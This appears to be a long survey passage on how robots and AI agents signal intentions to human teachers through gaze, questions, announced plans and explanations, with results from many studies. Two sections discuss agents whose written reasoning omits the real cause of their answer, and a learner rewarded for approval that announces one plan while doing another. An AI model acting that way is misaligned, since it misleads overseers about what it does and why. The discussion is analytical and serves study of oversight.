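Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, explained the cues beforehand and let people watch the arm move to each square. They ran this version twice, with 42 new people each time. In both runs, people who saw the eyes now predicted the target faster than people who saw a blank screen, by up to 0.89 seconds in the first run and 0.72 seconds in the second. In the first run, 4 of the 14 people who saw the eyes said they used them sometimes or never, compared with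 11 of 14 in the 2025 experiment.

The explanation probably contributed to this, but the researchers had also improved the cues. In 2025, the eyes briefly followed the moving arm, and some people could not tell whether they pointed to the near or the far row of squares. In 2026, the eyes stayed fixed on the target, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the rows. The people with arrows also got an explanation and clearer cues, but 9 of 14 still used the arrows sometimes or never, the same number as before.

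### What people can read from a look or a movement

The PR2's teachers could usually see where the robot was looking, but they did not know why. A robot may look at a bin because it expects an object to be put there, because it is about to act there or because it is scanning the room. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with eyes on a screen. Each pupil shows a small mirror image of whatever the robot is looking at, which makes the target clear but not the reason for looking.

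They asked 33 people to tell the robot to put an object on a plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot deliberately chose the wrong object or the wrong plate in two out of three trials. Nobody had explained the eyes to the participants. They stopped the robot after 9.5 seconds on average when its eyes showed the reflections and after 10.3 seconds when they did not (p < 0.05).

The gain could have been much larger. When the robot was going to choose the wrong plate, it looked at that plate well before its arm moved, and a few people stopped it about ten seconds earlier than they would have without the reflections. Most people seemed to notice the look but waited for the arm to move before they acted. The teacher of a decluttering robot cannot wait for an arm movement, because that robot only watches.

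One remedy is to add a second cue. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025), 28 people guessed which point on a touchscreen a humanoid robot was aiming at. The robot looked at the point, moved its arm part of the way towards it, or did both. People responded fastest to gaze alone and most accurately to gaze combined with pointing. Gaze alone always came first in the session, so practice may have improved people's accuracy with the later combinations, but it cannot explain why they responded fastest to gaze alone.

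Movement can also show what a robot has inferred about a person's goal, the same kind of information the PR2's gaze was meant to convey. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested this in a simulation in which people steered while a robot inferred their goal and helped them reach it. People correctly identified the inferred goal in 54% of trials when the robot moved normally, 96% when it exaggerated its path to make the goal clearer, and 99% when it exaggerated more. They also steered less with both levels of exaggeration, but the stronger one did not necessarily give them a better experience.

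A demanding task can leave people with little attention for a robot's gaze. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), ten people played a word game with a small humanoid robot. When the robot suggested a word, people took about 1.38 seconds to find it on the board, whether the robot had mostly been looking at the board or at them. This is weak evidence against gaze as a signal, because there were few participants and a robot looking at the board in general does not show people where a particular word is.

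People may also disregard a look that does not fit what they expect. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 39 people heard a request, such as for "something to drink", before a humanoid robot looked at either a bottled drink or a bottle of fabric softener. A letter then appeared under one of the bottles. People identified the letter faster when it appeared where the robot was looking, but only if the robot had looked at the bottle that matched the request.

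This could be a problem in the decluttering task, where the robot's look is most useful when it goes to a bin the teacher does not expect. But the experiment measured shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second, and a teacher who is deliberately watching the robot has more time to notice where it is looking.

### When the robot looks at the wrong place

A signal is reliable if it matches what the robot predicts or is about to do, even when the prediction is wrong. The PR2 looked at the wrong bin, the nearest one, because it predicted that the object would go there, and the teacher could use that look to correct the robot.

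Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch created such a mismatch in their 2026 experiments. Midway through the session, for two trials in a row, the eyes or arrows pointed to one square while the arm moved to another. Most people noticed, and for the next six trials those who saw the eyes were no longer significantly faster than those who saw a blank screen. They looked at the arm more and seemed to wait for it to move before answering.

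Average trust in the robot with eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 on a five-point scale in the first run, and from 3.82 to 2.54 in the second. After twelve more trials without a mistake, trust had risen to about 3.4 in both runs. Predictions also became faster again, but the advantage over a blank screen was not quite significant in the last part of either run.

So two false cues did temporary damage, but only because people were using the cues. A designer who explains the robot's signal therefore also makes a wrong signal more harmful. In the 2025 experiment, 9 of the 28 people who were shown eyes or arrows noticed the false cues, and trust did not fall.

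People can adjust to a robot that is often wrong. In another experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues, 49 people had to put a blue or yellow cube into one of two containers, depending on which of two striped bars contained more of the cube's colour. The robot looked at one container before they could respond. It looked at the correct one 80% of the time for 24 people and only half the time for the other 25.

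| Errors when the bars were hard to tell apart | Robot looked at the correct container | Robot looked at the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Robot right 50% of the time | 20% | 22% |

People mostly ignored the robot that was right half the time. When they were unsure, they followed the one that was right four times out of five, and its wrong looks misled them. If those wrong looks were spread evenly over hard and easy trials, people with the more reliable robot made errors on about 19% of the hard trials (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 31%), only slightly below the other group's 21%. When the bars were easy to tell apart, the robot's gaze made almost no difference in either group.

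Teachers in the decluttering studies always knew the correct bin, so the robot's gaze could not mislead them in this way. A teacher who is unsure of the rule might follow the robot's gaze. In the two-rule example, suppose the teacher sees the robot look at bin 1 and puts the outer object there. The robot treats this as confirmation, and its belief in the wrong rule rises from 80% to 0.72/0.73, or about 99%. It will turn to the wrong bin for the next such object at 89% of its top speed instead of 73%, which will make it look more confident to the teacher who reinforced its mistake.

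## Robots and software agents that ask or announce their plans

Nearly half of the PR2's teachers misread its gaze, but a robot can be more explicit by speaking or using a screen. At the table, the imaginary robot might ask, "Should I lift the cup by the handle?" Or it might announce, "I'm going to lift the cup by the handle," and go ahead unless the teacher stops it.

When a program asks a question, the teacher has to put aside whatever they were going to show next and answer it. If the program announces its plan instead, the teacher is free to object, suggest something else or say nothing. But the teacher has to keep watching, and the program has to infer whether silence means approval or inattention.

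A program that asks only when it is unsure will never ask when it is confident but wrong. If it announced its plans, the teacher would see the mistake in time to stop it. But a good question also shows the teacher which examples the program still needs, and an announcement would not.

### Simon's questions

Some robots have asked for help without words. Junior, a small robot that Thomaz and Cakmak studied in 2009, looked up at its teacher when an object was too near or too far to handle. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried more specific questions in a 2010 pilot study, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*. Nine people taught a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognise four symbols, each made of two paper pieces, one above the other. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one. The 24 pieces differed in colour, shape and size and could form 552 pairs.

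Simon's program kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples so far and asked about a pair on which those rules disagreed as much as possible. The paper uses single shapes to show how the list shrinks. Suppose the teacher has "red" in mind and begins with a small red circle. Seven rules fit: red, small, circle, small and red, red circle, small circle, and small red circle. Asking about a large green square would be useless, because all seven rules exclude it. A small green circle is a better choice, because three rules include it and four exclude it. When the teacher says no, only the four rules that mention red remain. A large red circle splits these four evenly, and a yes leaves "red" and "red circle". Asking about a small red square then separates these two.

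Simon could not yet speak, so it asked with gestures. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked at the group of shapes that contained the new piece, and lit up its ears in the colour it wanted. It shrugged when the teacher tested it on a pair and its rules disagreed. Seven people saw these signals, and the other two taught a version of Simon that neither asked nor shrugged.

Only two of the seven realised that the gestures were questions. The other five had other theories, such as that red ears meant Simon was angry.

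| Teachers | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Total time | Accuracy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who understood the questions | 93.75% | 20.3 minutes | 4.6 points |
| Two whose robot did not ask | 79.5% | 24.6 minutes | 3.2 points |
| Five who misread the questions | 70.8% | 31.9 minutes | 2.2 points |

The last column divides accuracy by total time. The paper's own efficiency figures are higher but rank the groups in the same order. In one place, the paper gives 70.8% as the average for the bottom two groups combined, but the five people who misread the questions did worst under either interpretation of that figure.

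None of these differences is statistically significant, and, as with the PR2, the people who understood the signals may have been better teachers anyway. It is fairer to group all seven people who saw the gestures. They averaged about 77% accuracy in 29 minutes, slightly worse and slower than the two who saw none. One person's results, however, suggest that understanding mattered. This teacher recognised the questions only at the third symbol, and Simon learned the third and fourth perfectly. Judging by the group average, it had learned the first two with about 75% accuracy.

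Chao and colleagues suggest that the gestures misled the other five about how Simon learned. People whose robot did not ask knew they had to keep track of the examples themselves, and worked through the possibilities systematically. The five seemed to assume Simon was keeping track. Simon learned nothing from almost 30% of their examples, compared with 16% for people who saw no gestures.

Even the two teachers who understood the questions were dissatisfied, because both wanted a more active role. One followed every suggestion and stopped keeping track of what Simon knew. When the questions ended, this teacher was "skeptical" that Simon had finished and tested it repeatedly. The other thought it inefficient to change only one piece at a time and felt like disobeying, but sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". The two people whose robot never asked questions were also dissatisfied. They wished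 it would ask, or that they could find out what it did not understand.

### How often a robot should ask

By the time of the follow-up, Simon could speak. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach it four symbols, each with a different rule for when it could ask:

- It never asked.
- It asked after every example.
- It asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
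- It asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples when it could ask questions, and the three ways of asking did not differ significantly. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers got it to learn exactly the right rule. However, everyone taught without questions first, and each way of asking was always paired with the same symbol, so practice or an easier symbol may explain some of the improvement.

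Questions also affected teachers' estimates of how much Simon had learned, which were too high when it never asked and too low when it did. Overestimating is more harmful because it leads people to stop too early. But underestimating wastes time, and teachers often continued after Simon had finished learning. Sessions with questions were not significantly shorter than those without, and teachers gave about as many useless examples in both.

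When Simon asked after every example, people felt less in control than under any other rule. They still rated control as about equally shared, at 4.46 on a scale where 7 meant that Simon had complete control. Some liked this rule, including one who said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded. When people had to choose between the two more restrained rules, two-thirds preferred the one that let Simon ask only on request.

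Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than under the two restrained rules, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected politeness to make people more likely to answer. One reason is that Simon could request only one new piece at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about a pair it could already classify before it could ask about a useful one. More of its questions were useless in this way under the restrained rules, and teachers often noticed and declined them. The researchers also suspect that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to give up control.

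Questions can make up for a teacher's poor understanding of how a program learns, because the program chooses the example and the teacher only has to classify it. Cakmak told Georgia Tech in 2012 that people are not very good at teaching robots because they do not understand how robots learn. That year, Cakmak and Thomaz compared three types of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. In the study, eighteen people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink.

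| Simon's question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I pour cereal like this?" (about a whole movement) | 14.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3 people | 10 people |
| "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" (a request for a demonstration) | 7.4 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 2 people | 3 people |
| "Can I pour at different heights?" (about one feature of the task) | 9.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 13 people | 5 people |

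Votes for the smartest type of question significantly favored questions about features (p = 0.001), but votes for the easiest type showed no significant preference. When 12 other people had to learn similar tasks from videos, 82% of the questions they asked were about features. However, the researchers had scripted Simon's questions and no learning program used the answers, so the experiment cannot show which type of question would help a robot learn most.

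The wording of a question can also show what the learner expects. One of the 12 people asked, "I can use either hand, right?" after starting to move the other hand. The question is nearly an announcement, because the learner has a plan and is giving the teacher a chance to object.

### Stopping an action before it happens

Nexi's teachers could judge an action before the robot took it. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*. Twenty people, most of whom had little or no experience with robots, helped a robot named Kobo finish a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar to a bowl. Before each action, a touchscreen highlighted what Kobo was going to do.

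Everyone used two versions. In one, they had ten seconds to stop the action, choose another or let it go ahead. In the other, they had five seconds to stop it and could not choose a replacement, but could judge the action as good or bad afterwards. If they did nothing, Kobo carried out its plan.

With a teacher, Kobo usually needed five or six runs to reach 80% of the maximum reward, compared with a median of 111 when the program learned alone. These figures leave out one person in the first version and two in the second whose robot never reached that level. Everyone who taught Kobo saw its plans, so the comparison shows the value of having a teacher but can't separate out the effect of announcing the plan. In a simulation, a teacher who did nothing except veto disastrous actions also made the program learn faster.

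The human teachers used the veto to guide Kobo as well as to prevent disasters. When they could not choose an action themselves, most stopped one proposal after another until Kobo suggested the action they wanted, and then praised it. This was slow, with a median time of about 28 minutes for ten runs, compared with 17 when people could choose. Eighteen of the 20 said they could communicate best in the version that let them choose.

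Announcing a plan can create a new ambiguity, because the teacher's feedback may refer to an earlier proposal instead of the action just taken. Kobo's program keeps a table of advice. It subtracts 1 from an action that the teacher vetoes or judges as bad, and adds 1 to an action that the teacher suggests or judges as good. Suppose Kobo proposes going to the shelf, and the teacher vetoes this. Kobo then proposes going to the bowl, which is correct, and the teacher allows it. But the teacher is annoyed by the first proposal and presses "bad" after the correct action. Both actions now stand at −1, so the table no longer shows which one the teacher wanted. One person repeatedly gave feedback this way, and Kobo learned poorly. Some others judged how well Kobo gripped an object, but the program took their feedback as a judgement of which action it had chosen.

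### When the robot questions its teacher

Koert and colleagues then gave the same people a task that they could not fully understand. Kobo had to sort objects into two boxes by weight, which it could measure but its teachers could not. The teachers could see only that some objects were blue and others orange, and the colours had nothing to do with the weights. They could usefully tell Kobo to pick up an object before taking it to a box, but could only guess which box was right.

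Kobo followed its teachers' advice at first. Later, if a teacher suggested an action that did not have the highest Q-value, Kobo might reply that it was not sure this was a good idea and propose its own choice. The teacher still made the final decision.

Only 8 of the 20 people accepted every challenge. Six refused more than 60% of them, including one who refused them all. Some people refused once or twice to see whether Kobo would have been right, then started to trust it. One wrote, "Me and the robot are a real team now." Another wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me." People wanted Kobo to give reasons, and they wanted to know whether it could see colours or feel weights. Most had already noticed that they did not understand the sorting rule, so not all of those who refused were confident that they knew better.

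Kobo still learned the task with every teacher, because it also got feedback after each object on whether the box was correct. It reached the maximum reward after a median of 11 or 12 objects, depending on the version, compared with 16.5 when the program learned alone. But a teacher who kept overruling Kobo could make it put objects in the wrong box even after it had learned the rule.

### Reasons for a proposal

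Kobo's teachers saw what it intended to do but not why. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps for robots to explain their reasons. In a computer game, 135 people each commanded three robot scouts that had to cross a dangerous, mostly hidden map. The scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect gold, and only the commander knew how much each goal mattered. In each round, every scout proposed a path, and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts had to infer the commander's priorities from these choices.

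The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed paths. The second also saw a brief reason, for example that a path was among the top 1% for saving time. The third saw the brief reason and a fuller explanation, for example that the scout prioritized saving time over exploring and collecting gold.

Suppose time matters most and a scout proposes a path that passes some gold. If the scout gives no reason, the commander cannot tell whether the path is the quickest route or a detour for the gold. The commander may reject it for wasting time, and the program will then treat the rejection as evidence that time matters less. A brief explanation from the scout prevents this misunderstanding.

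Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, to measure how well the scouts had learned the commander's priorities. Four goals form six pairs, so if there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What the commander saw | How well the scouts learned the priorities (τ) | Did commanders get better at judging what the scouts had learned? |
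|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No |
| Proposals and brief reasons | 0.4 | Yes |
| Proposals, brief reasons and full explanations | 0.5 | Yes, and they were the most accurate |

On average, the scouts put roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. Both groups with reasons did significantly better than the group without, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. All the scouts used the same program to plan and learn, so the improvement must have come from the commanders' choices. This is unusually direct evidence that a signal from the learner improves the teaching and that the learner then learns more. However, the scouts learned a set of priorities, and the researchers left for future work whether better priorities led to better results in the game.

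Understanding the learner better did not always make people better teachers. Commanders who saw the full explanations understood the scouts best, but their scouts did not learn significantly more than those in the brief-reason group. Commanders could answer the three proposals with only eight combinations of yes and no, so they may have had no way to use what they had learned from the longer explanations. They may also have been too busy with the map.

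The reasons made people's choices more useful to the scouts, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

A robot can also let its teacher see and correct the goal it has learned. In the 2010 thesis *Task transparency in learning by demonstration*, dePalma reports that people who could discuss the task with a robot corrected its goal in ways that may be impossible with demonstrations alone.

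### Language-model agents that show a plan

Software agents built on language models can write their plans in ordinary sentences, which people can edit. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied an agent that helped with everyday tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then. It wrote a plan, the user edited the plan, and the agent turned the edited version into actions, which it presented one step at a time in a simulated environment.

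The study examines both trust and performance. Users can easily trust the agent without correcting it well, and approve bad plans as readily as good ones instead of repairing only the bad ones. An experimenter therefore has to give people both kinds of plan, because if every plan is sound, trust and good judgement both lead to a high approval rate.

*Plan-Then-Execute* mainly measures performance by the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the actions on the current task. An edit can fix the plan for the current trip, but the model never trains on the edits, so the study does not measure whether the agent would write a better plan next time. Yuan and colleagues did measure what their scouts learned, but the scouts built their explanations from templates and had only four goals to learn about.

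### When the plan does not match the action

An agent may not carry out the plan that its teacher approved. The risk depends on how the program connects plans to actions. Kobo's program sent the highlighted action straight to the robot unless the teacher intervened, so the announcement and the action were the same entry in the program. A language-model agent writes a plan and translates it into actions in a separate step, where it can make new mistakes. For example, a user might approve "change 200 euros into dollars", and the agent might then enter the wrong account. This is a good reason to score plans and actions separately, and to let users check each action as well as the plan.

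It is harder to check whether an agent's stated reasons or doubts are genuine. When Kobo told a teacher that it was not sure about their suggestion, its Q-values did favour something else. But the "self-confidence" value that determined how often it spoke up stayed at 0 for the first seven objects and then rose by 0.2 with each object, regardless of what Kobo had learned. Simon's questions could also mislead, since a teacher would naturally take a question as a sign of doubt, and Simon sometimes asked about pairs it could already classify.

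A language model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. However, a model can write a sensible argument that leaves out the deciding factor. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to the model's instructions. If the hint changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause. A teacher who corrects the written reasoning may then leave the real cause of the mistake uncorrected.

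Shown plans are still useful despite this objection. A teacher can stop a disastrous action without knowing why the agent chose it, as long as the agent actually stops, and can compare the plan with a record of what the agent did. But if the teacher uses the agent's reasons to decide what to teach next, those reasons have to reflect how the agent made its choice. The scouts' reasons could do this because the program built them from the same estimates it used to choose a path. One could check by setting the estimated importance of saving time to zero and seeing whether both the path and the reason changed. A language model has no such short list of priorities to look up.

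### Learning to show pleasing plans

If approval of a plan counts as reward, a learner may learn to produce plans that people like to read. Suppose the imaginary robot can lift the cup by the handle, which its teacher prefers, or by the middle, which is quicker. The teacher gives a reward of 1 if the robot announces that it will use the handle and 0 if it announces the middle. The robot also gets 0.5 for finishing quickly, which it can do only by using the middle. If the teacher catches the robot breaking its announced plan, they give −1.

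| What the robot announces and does | Reward if the teacher never checks | Reward if the teacher checks 20% of the time | Reward if the teacher checks 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the handle, uses the handle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Announces the handle, grasps the middle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Announces the grasp, grasps the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that maximises reward will therefore break its announced plan unless the teacher checks more than half the time. This happens even without any intention to deceive, as long as the learner is free to act differently from its announcement and still collects the reward for making it.

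A designer can stop a program from announcing one plan and following another by making it carry out whatever it announces, as Kobo's did. But people can still reward the program for announcing a wrong plan that they like. Many of Kobo's teachers might have approved a plan to sort the objects by colour. If their approval had been the only reward, Kobo could have learned to announce this plan, carry it out and put about half the objects in the wrong box. Rewarding the result as well helps to prevent this, but only where somebody can tell whether the result is good.

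Another remedy is to treat approval as evidence of what the teacher wants, as the scouts did. They learned about the commander's priorities from rejected paths, and they had no score that rose with every acceptance. However, after each round the commanders rated their satisfaction with the proposals and explanations, and the program used these ratings to choose later explanations. The ratings could not change which path it preferred, but they could lead it to give the explanations people liked best, which may not be the ones that would help them notice a mistake.

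## Telling teachers how the learner learns

Teachers could see something about the learner from the PR2's gaze and the scouts' explanations, but they still had to work out how to teach it better. A more direct approach is to tell teachers how the learner learns, where their lesson went wrong or what to do next.

In principle, a more accurate mental model of the learner should help a person teach it. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023), simulated teachers watched a learner move around a simple grid, inferred its goal and how far it could see, and then chose the demonstration they expected to bring the most benefit for the least effort. Their learners did better than those whose teachers ignored differences between learners, and the advantage grew as the teacher's model became more accurate. However, people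 usually cannot calculate the best lesson from their mental model the way these simulated teachers did.

### What the teacher meant and what the robot learned

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), Richter, Wersing and Vollmer had 150 people teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle. The robot had to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in a row or column. It could learn up to 13 concepts, such as "blue" or the rule that colours must differ.

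In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens, and the robot learned any concept that the tokens fitted. It learned "blue" from three blue tokens, for example, and the rule about shapes from three tokens of different shapes. The teacher also wrote down what they meant to teach in no more than ten words, which the robot never saw. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, matched this description to the list of concepts, and a program compared the result with what the robot had just learned. So the "intention" in this experiment is the teacher's, unlike the intended actions that Kobo showed on its touchscreen.

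The comparison produces a mental model mismatch score for the round:

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned)

The score is 0 if the teacher intended everything the robot learned, and 1 if the teacher intended none of it or the robot learned nothing.

Richter and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to teach "different shapes and colors" and shows a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. The colours all differ, but two of the shapes are the same, so the robot learns only the rule about colours. The paper scores this round 0.5, but its formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, because the robot learned one concept and the teacher had intended it. To get 0.5, one has to divide by the number of concepts the teacher intended, which gives 1 − 1/2.

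The printed formula penalises teaching something by accident but not failing to teach something intended, while dividing by the number of intended concepts does the reverse. It is unclear which calculation produced the feedback in the experiment. Under the printed formula, a teacher could also avoid any penalty by writing "all colours, shapes and sizes" every time, which would score 0 whenever the robot learned anything.

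Either way, the score is only a rough measure of the teacher's mental model. A teacher who wrongly believes the robot reads the text box could write "unique colours", show three different colours and get a perfect score. To discourage this belief, the researchers told people the feedback came from a separate "supervisor".

They divided the participants into three groups of 50. Everybody wrote down their intentions and saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round, but the supervisor's feedback differed between groups.

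| Feedback from the supervisor | Average number of concepts taught | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the mismatch score | 10.52 (81% of the maximum) | 2.37 |
| Whether the robot had learned anything in the last round | 9.54 (73%) | 3.42 |
| None | 8.88 (68%) | 3.43 |

Teachers with the mismatch feedback taught roughly one more concept than those with the simpler feedback, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference is barely significant in a one-tailed test (t(98) = 1.66, p < 0.05), and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The advantage of mismatch feedback over no feedback is clearer (p = 0.0032, also one-tailed). The simpler feedback was not significantly better than none.

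The mismatch feedback could help by showing teachers when the robot has learned something they didn't mean to teach. Suppose a teacher means to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, and the robot learns "small". The mismatch feedback is negative, but the simpler feedback is positive because the robot learned something, and this may encourage the teacher to repeat the mistake.

The questionnaire results do not support Richter and colleagues' conclusion that their feedback also improved teachers' understanding. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the statement that they had a correct mental model of the robot at 2.06 with mismatch feedback, 2.24 with the simpler feedback and 2.28 with none. Those with mismatch feedback also felt less sure how the supervisor calculated its score (1.78, compared with 2.24). They may have learned to avoid certain mistakes without learning why those were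 mistakes. The researchers compared the number of concepts taught but not the mismatch scores, so we don't know whether the mismatch fell.

### Instructions that do not explain the algorithm

Telling people what to do may be enough if they can teach better without understanding the learner better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) chose this approach in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* because explaining an algorithm takes a long time, and even an expert may struggle to work out the best examples from the explanation.

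In their first experiment, 160 people on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two forms each, and a face was "angry" if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth was turned down, whatever its other 14 features. Each feature could be required in one form, required in the other or irrelevant, so the robot had to choose among 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible rules. Four well-chosen examples are enough to identify the correct rule.

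| Example | Angry? | What the robot can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any angry face | Yes | Every rule that this face breaks |
| 2. The same brows and mouth, with the other 14 features reversed | Yes | Every rule that requires any of those 14 features |
| 3. Face 2 with the brows changed | No | Every rule that does not require the brows |
| 4. Face 2 with the mouth changed | No | Every rule that does not require the mouth |

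Half of the participants received these steps as instructions. The others were told only to teach well with few examples, and could earn a bonus for doing so. After the number of examples that a perfect teacher would need, the robot's accuracy averaged 82% with instructions and 39% without (p < 0.001). By the end, 41 of the 80 instructed teachers had given examples that left only the correct rule, compared with 17 of the 80 others.

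People without instructions often changed one irrelevant feature at a time. This might help a human pupil, who would struggle to notice 14 changes at once, but it wasted examples on a program that compares every feature. Sixteen of them also said they tested the robot on faces and used its answers to guide their teaching. This gave them some insight into what it had learned, but was slow.

Even among the 80 instructed teachers, only 17 followed the steps perfectly, although 57 reported no difficulty. Many lost track of which features they had already changed, or forgot to change one back before changing the next.

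Cakmak and Thomaz tried looser advice in three smaller experiments. They told people to make the positive examples as different from one another as possible and to choose negative examples that were nearly positive. The advice also improved teaching with the faces, but less than the exact steps did, partly because people did not know how many examples to give. When people chose photographs to teach a program to recognise polar bears, the advice helped over the first few examples, but most programs ended up almost perfect with or without it. Some teachers also chose a panda as a near miss. A panda looks similar to a polar bear to a person, but the program compared only the colours in the photographs, and those were not close.

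### Learning to give rewards and demonstrations

Faces have a correct label, but a reward is harder to specify. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, taught people to give the rewards that one particular learner needed. The robot arm had to reach a target, and the ideal reward for each movement was

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

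Suppose the arm is 30 mm from the target. If it moves 30 mm and lands on the target, the reward is −0.01 × (900 + 900) = −18. If it moves 30 mm in the opposite direction, the reward is also −18. Most people would want to praise the first movement and punish the second, but this learner also takes later rewards into account. After the wrong movement, the arm is 60 mm from the target, so its next reward will be −36 or lower, while an arm resting on the target gets 0. The learner works out from this difference that the first movement was better. A TAMER learner, which considers only immediate reward, would learn nothing about direction from the same rewards.

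Twenty novices used a slider to give a robot rewards, eight rewards at a time. During practice, half also saw the ideal reward on a second slider. Both groups then taught without help. Guided practice improved the robot's learning by 89% on reaching a point, which the teachers had practised, and by 70% on reaching a line, which they had not. The curriculum introduced one relationship at a time, including the surprising fact that direction did not matter, so it was designed to correct the teachers' mental models as well as their slider positions. But the results show only that the rewards improved, because people could have learned a pattern of slider positions without understanding why it worked.

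The same researchers later found a larger and longer-lasting effect with demonstrations. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) gave a simulated robot only demonstrations that completed the task. When the path, grip and timing were consistent, the robot later grasped an object in 87.5% of its attempts. When any one of these varied, it succeeded in 10% or fewer. A teacher who judges a demonstration by whether it worked would therefore overlook the consistency this robot needs.

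The researchers trained ten novices with a headset that showed a corridor to move through, the correct angle for the gripper and a bar that turned red if they moved too fast. Ten others practised the same number of times without these cues. Nobody had the cues during the tests, and the researchers trained a new robot policy on each person's demonstrations.

| Test | Robot's success with guided teachers | With unguided teachers |
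|---|---|---|
| Lifting the practised block, before and after training | 14% → 75% | 17% → 15% |
| Lifting a cube that was not part of the training, before and after | 22% → 91% | 22% → 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in the right order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

Practice alone made almost no difference to the block or the cube. The teachers had no reason to change, because their demonstrations kept succeeding and they got no cues about what the robot needed. A much smaller pilot, *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), also gave teachers feedback on the quality of successful demonstrations. Of three novices who steered a robot, the one who received automatic written advice after each attempt improved faster than the other two, though three people are too few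 to establish much.

### Choosing the way the algorithm assumes

People can also train a machine by comparing two examples of its behaviour and choosing the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, and the learner practises using that function instead of waiting for a person to reward every action.

To infer rewards from people's choices, the program needs a rule for how people choose. In most programs, the rule is that people add up the rewards within each example and tend to prefer the higher total. Another possible rule is that people tend to prefer the example with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Regret resembles the advantage used by COACH, but it compares each action with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's current behaviour.

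The two rules can conflict. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination, which is worth 50 points. Each move subtracts 1 point, and each coin adds 1 point and can be collected only once.

| | Path A: three squares away from the destination, collecting three coins | Path B: three squares towards it, with no coins |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −3 + 3 = 0 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
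| Best possible final score | 0 + 50 − 9 = 41 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |

Someone who adds up the rewards prefers path A, and someone who minimises regret prefers path B. A program that assumes people add up the rewards will treat a choice of B as evidence that coins are worth less than they are, or that driving towards the destination is rewarding in itself.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three interventions meant to make people's choices fit the program's assumption. Everyone first learned the points in a similar delivery game. The first intervention displayed each path's total or regret beside it. This is a proof of concept, because in practice the program does not know the rewards in advance. The second trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question.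 Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to add up the points, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to minimise regret.

| Intervention | Choices that fit the total, without → with intervention | Choices that fit regret, without → with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
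| Training people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training people, then testing them in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

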